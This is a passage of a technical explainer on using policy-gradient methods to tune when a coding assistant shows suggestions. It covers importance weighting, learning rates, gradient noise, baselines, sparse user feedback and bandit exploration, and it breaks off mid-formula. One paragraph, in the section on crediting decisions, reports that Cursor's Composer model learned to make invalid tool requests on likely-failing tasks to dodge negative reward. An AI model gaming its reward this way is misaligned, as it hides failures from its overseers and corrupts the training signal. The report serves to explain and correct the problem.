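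The simplest way to estimate Q is to add up the rewards that follow an action. This gives the right gradient on average but learns slowly. Williams pointed out that when the only reward comes at the end of a long episode, the update spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before. Sutton and colleagues concluded that fast learning seems to require a second model that predicts future reward, and they proved that under certain conditions using its predictions doesn't bias the gradient. A rule that only shows or hides suggestions can mostly do without this model, because each decision has little effect on later rewards.

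### The conditions

The derivation relies on several conditions:

- Every action that might be worth taking must have a probability above zero. Otherwise the assistant never tries it and gets no evidence about it, however good it may be. The S-shaped curve never quite reaches 0 or 1, but it can come so close that the difference no longer matters.
- The probabilities must change smoothly with the settings. Without this, the program has no slope to follow.
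- The program must know the probability with which it chose each action.
- The records must come from the settings that the program is now updating, or the program must correct for the difference.
- Each response must reach the decision that caused it.
- The learning rate must suit the problem. If it is too large, a few chance responses can decide the outcome.

The reward R doesn't have to be differentiable, because the derivation never differentiates it. The program can use a number for each response without modeling how a programmer decides whether to press Tab.

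### Old records and importance weights

The derivation averages over actions that the current rule chose, so the data must be on-policy, meaning that the assistant collected them with the settings now being updated. Records from other settings can reverse the update. For example, suppose the program uses the alternative coding from the previous section, with 1 for an acceptance, 0 for a rejection and 0.25 for showing nothing, which has the same 25% target. The assistant gathered its records at c = 0.6, where it showed suggestions with confidence 0.6 half the time, and the program now uses them to update c = 0.5.

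Programmers accept 40% of these suggestions, so the cut-off should fall, and the correct slope is −0.29. But the average computed from the old records is +0.38, which would raise the cut-off. The rule hid half of these suggestions when the records were made, but hides only 27% of them at c = 0.5, so the records contain too many hidden suggestions. Under this coding, each one pushes the cut-off up. With the running example's usual rewards, the old records would give a slope of −0.20, which has the right sign but is about a third too small in magnitude.

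The standard correction multiplies each record by an importance weight:

w = (probability of the action under the current settings) / (probability under the settings that chose it)

The update then becomes

new c = c + α × w × r × d ln π(a)/dc

where π is the current rule. In the example, showing gets a weight of 0.731 / 0.5 = 1.46 and hiding gets 0.269 / 0.5 = 0.54. With these weights, the old records give −0.29, as they should.

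The denominator of the weight is the propensity, the probability with which the policy in use at the time chose the logged action, so the assistant records it with each response. The logged figure can be wrong if another part of the program also decides what appears. For instance, the editor might drop suggestions that arrive too late. If it drops one in five, the true probability is about 0.58 when the log has 0.73, and the weights will be off by the same factor.

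Importance weights become less reliable as the new settings move further from the old ones. If c falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a response to a suggestion with confidence 0.3 gets a weight of 4.2, because the old rule rarely showed such suggestions. The weight for a sequence of decisions is the product of their individual weights. Ten decisions with a weight of 1.46 each would give about 45, so one sequence could dominate a batch. Large weights on a few records also contribute to overfitting. Weighting cannot make up for actions that the old rule never took, or for programmers responding differently because the assistant has changed.

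Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits this problem by clipping the weight. The designer chooses a small number ε, such as 0.2. The program then gains nothing by raising the weight of a better-than-average action above 1 + ε or lowering the weight of a worse-than-average action below 1 − ε. As Lambert explains, this lets the program take several steps on the same batch without changing the policy too much.

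### Crediting the right decision

The program can learn about the cut-off from a response only if it matches the response to the right suggestion. A programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it ten seconds later, or dismiss one because the previous one was annoying. If the program matches responses to suggestions at random, acceptance looks equally likely at every level of confidence, and the cut-off drifts towards showing every suggestion or none, depending on the overall acceptance rate.

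Missing responses do similar damage. Suppose that programmers accept two of every ten suggestions of one kind, press Escape on one and keep typing without responding to the other seven. If the log includes only explicit responses, the acceptance rate appears to be 67% instead of 20%, and the program lowers the cut-off when it should raise it.

Cursor had a version of this problem with Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training originally discarded every example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

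### The learning rate

At a learning rate of 0.01, the single acceptance in the worked example moved the cut-off by 0.02. At a rate of 0.5, the same acceptance would move the cut-off from 0.5 to about −0.51. The assistant would then show almost every suggestion, and the mistake would be hard to undo. A suggestion with confidence 0.3 would appear 99.97% of the time, and the slope of its log-probability would be almost zero, so each rejection would raise the cut-off by only about 0.0004, even at the same rate.

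Williams described the same danger in a simple REINFORCE rule that chooses between two actions. On average, its updates always move it towards the better action, but it always ends up choosing only one action and has some chance of settling on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two barriers, which can hit the left barrier first even if it tends to drift right.

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) uses a continuous-time approximation to study how small the learning rate may have to be when a policy has a separate setting for each action. Let Δ be the difference in average reward between the best action and the next best, and let regret be the reward lost by not always taking the best action. With two actions, any learning rate below Δ keeps regret low. With more actions, the rate may have to be as small as Δ², ignoring constant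 factors. For Δ = 0.15, these limits are 0.15 and about 0.02. Lattimore shows why the smaller limit may be needed by constructing a case with two nearly equal good actions and many bad ones. Unless the rate is very small, the policy in effect picks one of the good actions at random while it is still learning to avoid the bad ones, and it may then take extremely long to correct a wrong choice.

These results suggest that the example's rate of 0.01 is larger than it looks, although they do not apply directly to a rule with a cut-off. The steepness k scales both the slope of the log-probability and the effect of a new cut-off on the probability of showing. For a single level of confidence, a rate of 0.01 with k = 10 corresponds to 0.5 in Lattimore's version, over three times the 0.15 that guarantees low regret. The guarantee allows for noisier rewards than the example's, so 0.5 might still work.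 A real assistant would probably need smaller steps, or updates that average many responses.

A common solution is to reduce the learning rate over time. The convergence proof of Sutton and colleagues requires step sizes that shrink towards zero but whose sum grows without limit, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... This lets the settings move as far as they need to and still converge. The proof guarantees convergence only to a local optimum. A constant rate keeps the cut-off fluctuating around its best value, but lets it adjust if programmers' preferences change.

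### Why a hard cut-off gives no usable gradient

A tiny change in a hard cut-off usually changes no logged decision, so the slope of the log-probability is zero and the program multiplies every reward by zero. If a suggestion lies exactly at the cut-off, the probability jumps and has no slope. *SPOT* (2025), a paper about policies made of threshold tests, treats these policies as discontinuous and gives the same reason why ordinary gradient training does not work on them.

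Expected reward may still depend smoothly on a hard cut-off. If confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, raising c slightly removes the suggestions just above it, along with their contribution to the reward. But this slope depends only on suggestions right at the cut-off, and the update cannot estimate it from individual decisions. With a soft rule, this information comes from suggestions in a band around the cut-off. With k = 10, a suggestion at the cut-off has the most influence on the average update, and one whose confidence is 0.2 away has about 40% as much.

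#### Softening the rule

The easiest solution is to tune the soft rule and then, if people need a predictable rule, use its cut-off in a hard one. But the best cut-off may differ between the two rules. In the example with four levels of confidence, the best cut-off for the soft rule is about 0.46 when k is 10. A hard rule with that cut-off shows the suggestions at 0.60 and 0.80, which is the best choice. When k is 5, the best soft cut-off is about 0.31. A hard rule with that cut-off also shows the suggestions at 0.45, which reduces its total reward from 0.50 to 0.45. A steeper curve reduces this mismatch but provides less evidence about suggestions far from the cut-off.

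Larger rules, such as decision trees, can lose more performance when their probabilities are hardened into fixed tests. A decision tree uses a series of threshold tests to reach an action or a prediction, and a soft tree replaces each test with a probability. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) compared soft trees with their hardened versions on eight classification tasks. Accuracy stayed the same on two tasks but fell from 84.2% to 76.4% on another. These trees used small neural networks in their tests, so a tree with simple thresholds might lose a different amount.

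#### Adding noise to the settings

Another option is to keep the rule hard and randomise its cut-off. The program draws a trial value c′ near the current cut-off c and shows a suggestion if x is at least c′. If it draws a new value for every decision from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, with scale 1/k, the assistant behaves exactly like the soft rule. Williams noted this equivalence.

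The program can instead keep one trial value for a whole session. The assistant then follows the same hard rule throughout, and a programmer can see what it does. This avoids a problem with soft rules, where an odd decision may be only an unlikely draw. After the session, the program treats the trial value as the action and the session's average reward as r. If it drew c′ from a normal distribution with mean c and standard deviation σ, the slope of the log-probability is (c′ − c)/σ². So the program moves c towards trial values that received more reward than the recent average, and away from those that received less. Such methods are called parameter-exploring policy gradients.

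The rule can now be as abrupt as the designer likes, because the program never computes its slope. But each session tests only one trial value, however many suggestions the programmer responded to. According to the Natural Language Understanding Wiki, a volunteer-written site, Rückstieß and colleagues (2010) found that adding noise to the settings worked better than adding it to the actions in some experiments, all with continuous actions such as the force of a motor. The wiki's writer doubts that the method would work for discrete choices, since a small change in the settings may change no decision. A cut-off has this problem only if the noise is so narrow or the session so short that no suggestions fall between the different trial values.

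#### Comparing nearby settings

The program can also estimate the slope directly by running the assistant at two cut-offs and comparing average rewards, a method called finite differences. With the four levels of confidence, a hard rule averages 0.1125 per suggestion at c = 0.40 and 0.125 at c = 0.50. The estimated slope is 0.0125 / 0.10 = 0.125, so the program should raise the cut-off. If it had compared 0.31 with 0.39, it would have found no difference, because no suggestion has a confidence between those values. When the cut-offs are very close together, chance differences in people's responses also outweigh the real difference.

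Finite differences need a separate comparison for each setting, so tuning hundreds of weights takes far more comparisons than tuning one cut-off. Evolution strategies avoid this by randomly changing all the settings at once. They try many variations and move the settings towards those that scored well.

Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use only the scores and no slopes. Researchers have recently applied them to human feedback. The method in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) slightly changes the policy's settings, and people say whether they prefer the behaviour of the original or the changed version. The method converts the share who prefer the changed version into a difference in reward, which it uses to estimate the gradient. If the conversion uses the same S-shaped curve as the soft rule, a 70% preference means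 a difference of about 0.85. People also judge whether the behaviour is harmless, so that the update can respect a safety limit.

*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a bound on the error that such an estimate inherits from asking a limited number of people. The bound is proportional to

(√d / μ) × √(log M / M)

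where d is the number of settings, μ is the size of the change and M is the number of judgements for each comparison. Going from 10 judgements to 100 cuts the bound by a factor of only about 2.2. Halving the size of the change doubles it. A rule with one setting has a great advantage here, since a policy with 10,000 settings has a bound 100 times as large. Other researchers have nevertheless tried zeroth-order methods on large language models, as in *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025). Work on safety limits has also continued, with *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

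These methods suit tasks where people can watch two complete behaviours side by side. A programmer can't easily compare an afternoon at one cut-off with the same afternoon at another, so comparing average rewards from ordinary acceptances and rejections is more practical for the coding assistant.

#### Training hard trees by gradient

A rule with several tests has many thresholds to set at once, and trying variations of all of them becomes slow. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained hard trees with PPO using a straight-through operator. When the tree acts, the program computes the value of an S-shaped curve for each test and rounds it to 0 or 1, so 0.73 counts as a yes. When it calculates the update, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the curve. At the end of each branch, the tree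 still chooses among actions at random, so it keeps trying alternatives.

This way, people read the same tree that the program trained. In their pendulum-balancing example, converting a neural network or soft tree into a hard tree after training lost much of the performance. Their own trees averaged about 50 nodes and performed about as well as neural networks on most of the tasks. Training was less stable, however, because a change to the first test can send many situations down a different branch. To counter this, they used larger batches and collected more data between updates as the policy improved. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) extends the same approach to groups of trees and to tasks outside reinforcement learning.

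The straight-through slope is approximate because it is calculated from a smoother rule than the one that makes the decisions. Panda and colleagues argue that such errors can build up over a long training run. To avoid these errors, they write the tree as a small neural network whose highest output always matches the hard tree's choice. Each test in their tree compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, much like Copilot's old filter.

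Their trees scored 252.5 on average on a simulated moon landing with four possible actions, compared with 245 for neural networks and 183.6 for similar trees trained with a straight-through operator. They trained five policies with each method. Both kinds of tree got the maximum score on an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart. The comparison didn't include the trees of Marton and colleagues, and the rewards came from simulators, not people. For a single cut-off, a soft rule is simpler and needs neither technique.

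### The update in a deployed editor

Cursor trains its deployed Tab model with this update, although the policy is a large neural network rather than a short rule. The program samples the model's suggestions to users, checks whether the user accepted each one, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability. This gradient has a component for each of the network's weights, and standard software calculates them all.

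Jackson and colleagues dealt with the on-policy requirement by quickly deploying each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and gathering fresh responses, in the 1.5- to 2-hour cycle described earlier. If requests arrive evenly through the day, each cycle covers about 25 to 33 million of them. The team published a comparison only with the previous model, so the 21% drop in suggestions and the 28% rise in the acceptance rate may partly reflect other changes.

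Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. It tests each version for unexpected drops in performance before release. In a controlled comparison, edits by the updated model stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Even with fresh data and a very large number of users, the Composer team found the training signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress.

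## How noisy the update is and how many approvals it takes

The policy-gradient update is correct on average, but a single update often moves the cut-off the wrong way. In the running example, a suggestion has confidence 0.6, the cut-off is 0.5 and programmers accept 40% of such suggestions, so the cut-off should fall. After one decision, it falls 29% of the time, rises 44% of the time and stays the same 27% of the time. It falls on average only because an acceptance moves it three times as far as a rejection.

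### The variance of the gradient estimate

The usual measure of this noise is the variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the estimate. For one decision, the estimate is the reward times the slope of the log-probability:

| Outcome | Probability | Reward × slope |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows, programmer accepts | 0.29 | −2.02 |
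| Assistant shows, programmer rejects | 0.44 | +0.67 |
| Assistant hides | 0.27 | 0 |

For one decision, the mean is −0.295 and the mean of the squares is 1.39. Subtracting 0.295² from 1.39 leaves a variance of 1.30, so the standard deviation (the noise) is 1.14, nearly four times the size of the mean (the signal).

Averaging n independent decisions divides the standard deviation by √n, which gives the standard error of the average. To put the mean two standard errors from zero, the program needs

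n = (2 × 1.14 / 0.295)² ≈ 60 decisions

An average over 60 decisions has the wrong sign about 2% of the time, compared with about 18% for an average over ten.

The number needed depends mostly on how far the acceptance rate is from the break-even rate of 25%:

| Acceptance rate at x = 0.6 | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | Decisions needed | Of which shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.688 | 1.20 | 12 | 9 |
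| 40% | −0.295 | 1.14 | 60 | 44 |
| 30% | −0.098 | 1.06 | 460 | 340 |
| 26% | −0.020 | 1.01 | 10,500 | 7,700 |

Halving the distance between the acceptance rate and break-even roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. But mistakes near break-even also lose less reward. At an acceptance rate of 26%, showing a suggestion earns only 0.01 more on average than hiding it.

A smaller learning rate doesn't reduce these numbers, because it shrinks the useful part of each update and the noise by the same factor. The steps are smaller, but finding the right direction still takes as many decisions.

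Real suggestions also have many levels of confidence, and their effects on the cut-off partly cancel. In the earlier example with four equally common levels, the best soft cut-off was about 0.46. At c = 0.5, the mean gradient over all four levels is −0.045, and the program needs about 2,500 decisions before its estimate is two standard errors from zero. Moving the cut-off to 0.46 would raise the average reward by about 1%. A program with a few hundred responses can find a reasonable cut-off but can't refine it.

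The logs that Mozannar and colleagues studied contained about 316 shown suggestions per programmer. That is nearly enough to settle the 30% case in the table, but far short of the roughly 1,300 that the mixed case requires. The required numbers assume independent responses. Ten rejections from one irritated programmer are weaker evidence than ten from ten different people, so a rule tuned on a small team needs more responses than the formula gives.

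### Comparing two finished rules

A team may simply want to know whether a new rule is better than the old one. Suppose people approve of 80% of the old rule's decisions and 85% of the new one's. The standard calculation uses a test that finds a difference by mistake 5% of the time when there is none, and that detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The number of ratings needed for each rule is

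n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

So the team needs about 1,800 ratings in total. If the new rule's approval rate were 90%, about 200 ratings of each rule would be enough.

### How often people rate

Collecting 1,800 ratings can take a long time. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied Google's internal coding assistant, Cider Chat, which has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users exchanged about 36,000 turns with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. At that rate, they would take about a year and a half to supply 1,800 ratings.

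Other products get even fewer. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant. They point out that pressing the button does almost nothing for the user's current task and has little immediate benefit. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a higher figure of 1–3%, but this is the share of users who ever give such feedback, not the share of responses that receive it, and one user may receive hundreds of responses.

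A very large service can make up for a low approval rate with volume. Meta compared three versions of its model on at least a million prompts each, and two versions trained to earn hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and 28%. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, so two identical versions would typically differ by 4% or 5% by chance. The 28% rise is far larger than that, but the 9.7% rise is only about two standard errors from zero unless each version was tested on many more than a million prompts.

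The coding assistant has an advantage here because a programmer must press Tab to use a suggestion. Almost every suggestion it shows is therefore either accepted or rejected, although a rejection may only mean that the programmer kept typing.

### The information in a lopsided answer

Even when people do respond, the answer may carry little information. Information theory measures this in bits. If a yes has probability p, the average information in one answer is

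H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no carries 1 bit of information. If people say yes 90% of the time, a yes carries 0.15 bits because it was expected and a no carries 3.3 bits, for an average of 0.47 bits per answer. Whether a message on Meta's chatbot receives a heart carries about 0.01 bits.

These figures are upper limits, since most of the information in an answer concerns the particular suggestion and the person's mood. If someone sees a single rating without knowing which of the two rules, with approval rates of 80% and 85%, produced it, the rating carries 0.67 bits of information. Only about 0.003 of those bits concern which rule it came from, which is why the comparison takes so many ratings.

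A high approval rate therefore makes a rule harder to improve. If people approve of 90% of its decisions, 100 ratings contain about ten disapprovals, and the learning method must use those ten to identify the situations the rule handles badly.

### Subtracting a baseline

The standard way to reduce noise without collecting more data is to subtract a baseline, b, from each reward:

new c = c + α × (r − b) × d ln π(a)/dc

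This leaves the average update unchanged, for a reason that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives in one line. The baseline adds −b times the average slope of the log-probability, and that average is

Σ π(a) × d ln π(a)/dc = Σ dπ(a)/dc = 0

The probabilities of showing and hiding add up to 1, so when one rises the other falls by the same amount. In the example, 0.731 × (−2.69) + 0.269 × 7.31 = 0. The baseline can depend on the situation, but not on the action the program has just drawn.

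A baseline helps most when all the rewards share a large constant. Under the alternative coding, in which showing nothing earns 0.25, every reward is 0.25 higher than usual. The mean gradient stays the same, but the variance rises from 1.30 to 2.93, so the program needs about 135 decisions instead of 60. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 brings the number back to 60.

With the usual rewards, a baseline can remove almost none of the update's variance. Only about 2% of the variance here comes from the program's random choice to show or hide a suggestion. The rest comes from programmers accepting some suggestions and rejecting others of the same kind, which no baseline can predict.

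The wrong baseline can even add noise. Many programs subtract the policy's average reward, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* gives as the choice that minimises variance. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) constructs a counterexample with two actions and the same S-shaped curve as the soft rule. Once the policy takes the better action more than two-thirds of the time, subtracting the average reward increases the variance. The running example is past that point, since the assistant shows the suggestion 73% of the time. Subtracting its average reward of 0.11 raises the variance from 1.30 to 1.36.

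*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the best baseline by finding the b that minimizes the variance. The result is an average of the rewards that also weights each action by its squared slope. In the running example, the best baseline is 0.04, which lowers the variance only to 1.27.

Baselines reduce the noise more for language models. Pan and colleagues measured the noise in the first update for three sizes of the Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, and found that a baseline cut the variance by about 30%. Their own method also subtracts a prediction of how much each later choice helped or hurt, which reduced the variance further for two of the three sizes. In those tests, however, a program marked the answers, and it gives the same answer the same mark every time. Two programmers may respond differently to the same suggestion, and Pan and colleagues say they have not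 yet tested that kind of randomness.

Baselines may also do more than reduce noise. For a variant called natural policy gradient, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that they help mainly by making updates less aggressive, which keeps the policy from committing to one action too early.

### When satisfied people stop responding

Baselines can do harm when people stop giving feedback. Suppose the assistant learns from ratings instead of the Tab key, with 1 for a thumbs-up, −1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for no rating. At first programmers rate often, the average reward is 0.3, and the program uses 0.3 as its baseline. Then they get used to good suggestions and stop rating them. Each good suggestion without a rating now counts as 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, as if the programmer had mildly disapproved, so the update makes the assistant less likely to show suggestions that programmers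 like.

How bad this gets depends on what the program does with hidden suggestions. If it also gives each of them −0.3, they push the cut-off down as much, on average, as the shown ones push it up. The proof above still holds, and the silence adds only noise. The standard deviation is 1.33 per decision, which is more than in the original example, and there is no longer any signal.

A program might easily leave out hidden suggestions, because nobody can rate what they haven't seen. Nothing would then cancel the upward push. At a learning rate of 0.01, ten unrated showings in a row would reduce the chance of showing a suggestion with confidence 0.6 from 73% to 48%. A baseline that follows the recent average would eventually fall to 0 and end the push, but the assistant would by then be less likely to show good suggestions.

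COACH, the method that treats feedback as an advantage, avoids this because it subtracts no baseline, so silence counts as 0 and does not change the settings. MacGlashan and colleagues consider it useful for trainers to gradually praise a good action less as the learner adopts it, because they can then stop without announcing that training is over. In a program that subtracts a baseline set by earlier praise, the same habit would wrongly count against the good action.

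Leaving out unrated decisions brings back the problem of missing responses, because the rated ones often aren't typical. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even if they enjoy it. Nam and colleagues judged the tone of developers' follow-up messages in Cider Chat with a language model, which classified about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive. Developers often have to write again when an answer is wrong, but seldom when it is right.

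At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a chatbot response would receive a heart. They labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so the zeros included every response that people liked without reacting. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. The labels therefore worked well for predicting hearts, which is a narrower goal than predicting satisfaction. The model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom react to them with a heart.

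Designers can also tell people how the learner will interpret their silence. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Cederborg and others told some trainers that the learner would take silence as approval and told others that it would take silence as disapproval. The instructions changed how people used silence, and the learner did well only if it interpreted silence accordingly.

### Cobot

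An experiment from 2000 is the closest early case to the tuning described here. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to talk. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: staying silent, one of four ways to start a topic, one of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game in which people declare that they share a feeling), a comment on the mood of the room, or an introduction between two users.

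Users could type commands to reward or punish Cobot at any time. Cobot also counted some of LambdaMOO's existing gestures, such as hugging and spanking, as weaker signals. It credited each response to its most recent action of these nine kinds. This added noise, because some users were responding to its other behaviour, such as its answers to their questions.

The policy was close in form to a weighted rule. For each user, Cobot kept a separate set of weights linking features of the situation, such as how busy the room was and whether someone had recently started a roll call, to the nine actions. It adjusted the weights with a variant of the policy-gradient method of Sutton and colleagues, and combined the policies of whoever was present. Separate policies kept a few enthusiastic users from controlling Cobot's behaviour for everyone, but they also left each policy with very little feedback.

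Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions, and 3,171 of them, about 5%, drew a reward or punishment. This feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 responded 20 times or fewer and 15 responded 50 times or more. One user, User M, supplied 594 responses. The other 253 averaged about ten each, or roughly one for each kind of action.

Most of the learned policies stayed close to uniform, so Cobot chose each of the nine actions almost equally often. Isbell and colleagues explain that most users gave too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and that some may not have had one. User M clearly liked roll calls, and the policy learned for M chose them with probability 0.99. User S, who gave 69 responses, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy learned for S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under a uniform policy. These cases are consistent with the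 calculations above, but two users with strong preferences can't establish how much feedback others would need.

Cobot's average reward fell over time, although a successful learner should earn more reward as it improves. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) give two reasons in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*. Users valued novelty, so an action that amused them at first could later annoy them. And once Cobot behaved as they wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. Users M and S both gave less feedback over the months, even though Cobot's behaviour had shifted strongly towards their preferences.

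The researchers therefore judged Cobot in other ways. They ranked the nine actions by User M's rewards and by the learned policy's probabilities, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Cobot also chose more roll calls when User M was in the room. These results are good evidence that the method followed its feedback, but weaker evidence that User M was happier with the result, because the rewards used to check the policy had also trained it.

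### Much larger amounts of feedback

Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day. If each request counted as one decision, a two-hour cycle would supply about 500 times as many decisions as Cobot made in five months. If those decisions were independent, they would be enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 25.02% from the break-even rate of 25% for a rule with one cut-off.

According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer, Cursor's model for larger tasks, needs large batches even though each training cycle draws on billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). This is probably partly because a user's response to an edit has to serve as feedback on the thousands of small choices that produced it. The coding assistant makes only one choice per suggestion, so it can learn from far fewer responses.

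## Trying new behaviour against keeping what is approved

The counts in the previous section assume that the assistant keeps showing the suggestions it needs to learn about. But the rule being tuned also determines which suggestions programmers see, and therefore which responses the program collects. An assistant that repeats only what has worked so far may never find anything better, but if it keeps trying alternatives, programmers will see some worse suggestions.

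The simplest model of this conflict is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a random reward. Each action has a fixed average reward that the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. Exploitation means taking the action that currently looks best, while exploration means taking another action to learn about it.

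The usual measure of success is regret, which Baudry, Johnson and colleagues define in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* as the gap between the average reward of the best action and that of the chosen action, added up over all decisions. Suppose programmers approve of one action 60% of the time and of another 50%. Each choice of the worse action then adds 0.1 to the regret. Over 1,000 decisions, always choosing it would lose 100 approvals on average, and choosing at random would lose 50.

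If a learner settles on the worse action, its regret grows linearly with the number of decisions. A good learner makes this mistake less often over time, so its regret grows only logarithmically. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no method that does well on all such problems can beat logarithmic growth in the long run. For approval rates of 60% and 50%, the minimum regret is about 11 lost approvals for every tenfold increase in decisions.

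### Hidden suggestions get no ratings

In the coding assistant, only showing a suggestion produces evidence, because nobody responds to a hidden one.

Suppose the assistant uses a hard cut-off of 0.5, and the program estimates the acceptance rate at each level of confidence from the responses so far. Programmers accept 40% of the suggestions at 0.60, so the assistant should show them. But 34% of the time, programmers accept at most one of the first five. The estimate is then 20% or less, below the break-even rate of 25%, and the program raises the cut-off to 0.7. The assistant then hides every suggestion at 0.60, so the program gets no more responses to them and never revises its estimate. Each hidden suggestion reduces the expected reward by 0.15. Waiting for 20 showings before deciding reduces the chance of this mistake to about 5%.

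The opposite mistake, setting the cut-off too low, corrects itself because the assistant shows bad suggestions, programmers reject them, and the program raises the cut-off. A program that never explores therefore tends to end up showing too few suggestions.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies this one-sided feedback in general. A bank, for instance, finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. For each wrong decision, the paper counts a loss equal to the distance between the case's expected response and the cut-off. In the running example that distance is |p − 0.25|, where p is the acceptance rate, so this loss equals regret.

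A greedy learner, which always acts on its current best estimate, can provably stay wrong forever. In the example used for the proof, a tenth of all cases share no features with the rest, and their true average is just above the cut-off. With a fixed probability, the initial data puts the estimate for these cases just below the cut-off. The learner then rejects all of them, and the other cases provide no information that could correct the estimate. A rule that fits one smooth curve to acceptance at all levels of confidence has some protection, because responses at 0.80 also affect its estimate at 0.60.

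*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) proves that if a rule accepts only people who score above a threshold, and learns only from those it accepts, its estimates of where people's scores lie stay too high however much data it collects.

Jiang and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and accept the case if the total is above the cut-off. The margin is larger for cases unlike those the learner has already seen. Their guarantee requires about 1/ε² rounds to bring the average loss down to ε, while the guarantee for a learner that accepts everything at first and then stops learning requires about 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 rounds compared with a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

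An older solution comes from Helmbold and others, who named the problem "apple tasting". They randomly turned some rejections into acceptances, less often over time. But Jiang and colleagues report that when Sculley tried this on spam filters, it worked less well than a simple greedy strategy, so exploration doesn't always help. Exploration also doesn't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules that is learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the right answer is revealed every time, is also learnable under one-sided feedback without randomness. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that can also choose which case to judge next, which a coding assistant mostly can't do.

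The soft rule already explores below its cut-off. At c = 0.7 and k = 10, it shows 27% of the suggestions at 0.60. With a steeper curve, k = 50, it shows fewer than 1% of them and so collects almost no evidence about them.

### Three ways of choosing between two actions

Researchers have developed methods that explore more deliberately. Suppose the assistant can display a suggestion as inline grey text (A) or in a small box beside the line (B). Programmers approve of A 60% of the time and B 50% of the time. An approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The assistant has tried each display ten times, and by bad luck A has 4 approvals and B has 6. After ten trials of each, B has more approvals than A about a quarter of the time.

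A greedy program compares the averages, 0.4 and 0.6, and chooses B. As more responses come in, B's average settles near 0.5, still above 0.4, so the program may never return to A. The comparison also ignores how many ratings each average is based on. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) shows that extra ratings for only one of two products can increase a greedy learner's worst-case regret. One reason is that the learner then prefers a product with a single top rating to one with a slightly lower average from many ratings.

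Epsilon-greedy makes the greedy choice most of the time and picks an action at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1:

1. The program draws a random number. Nine times in ten, it chooses B, which has the higher average.
2. One time in ten, it picks A or B with equal probability, so A gets 5% of all decisions.
3. It records the response and updates the average of the action it chose.

If the responses match the true rates, A's average catches up with B's after about 200 more decisions. The program then mostly picks A, but still picks B 5% of the time. This loses 5 approvals per 1,000 decisions for as long as ε stays the same, so designers often reduce ε over time.

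Upper confidence bound methods, or UCB, give each action its average plus a bonus for uncertainty, and choose the higher total. A common version is

score = average + √(2 ln t / n)

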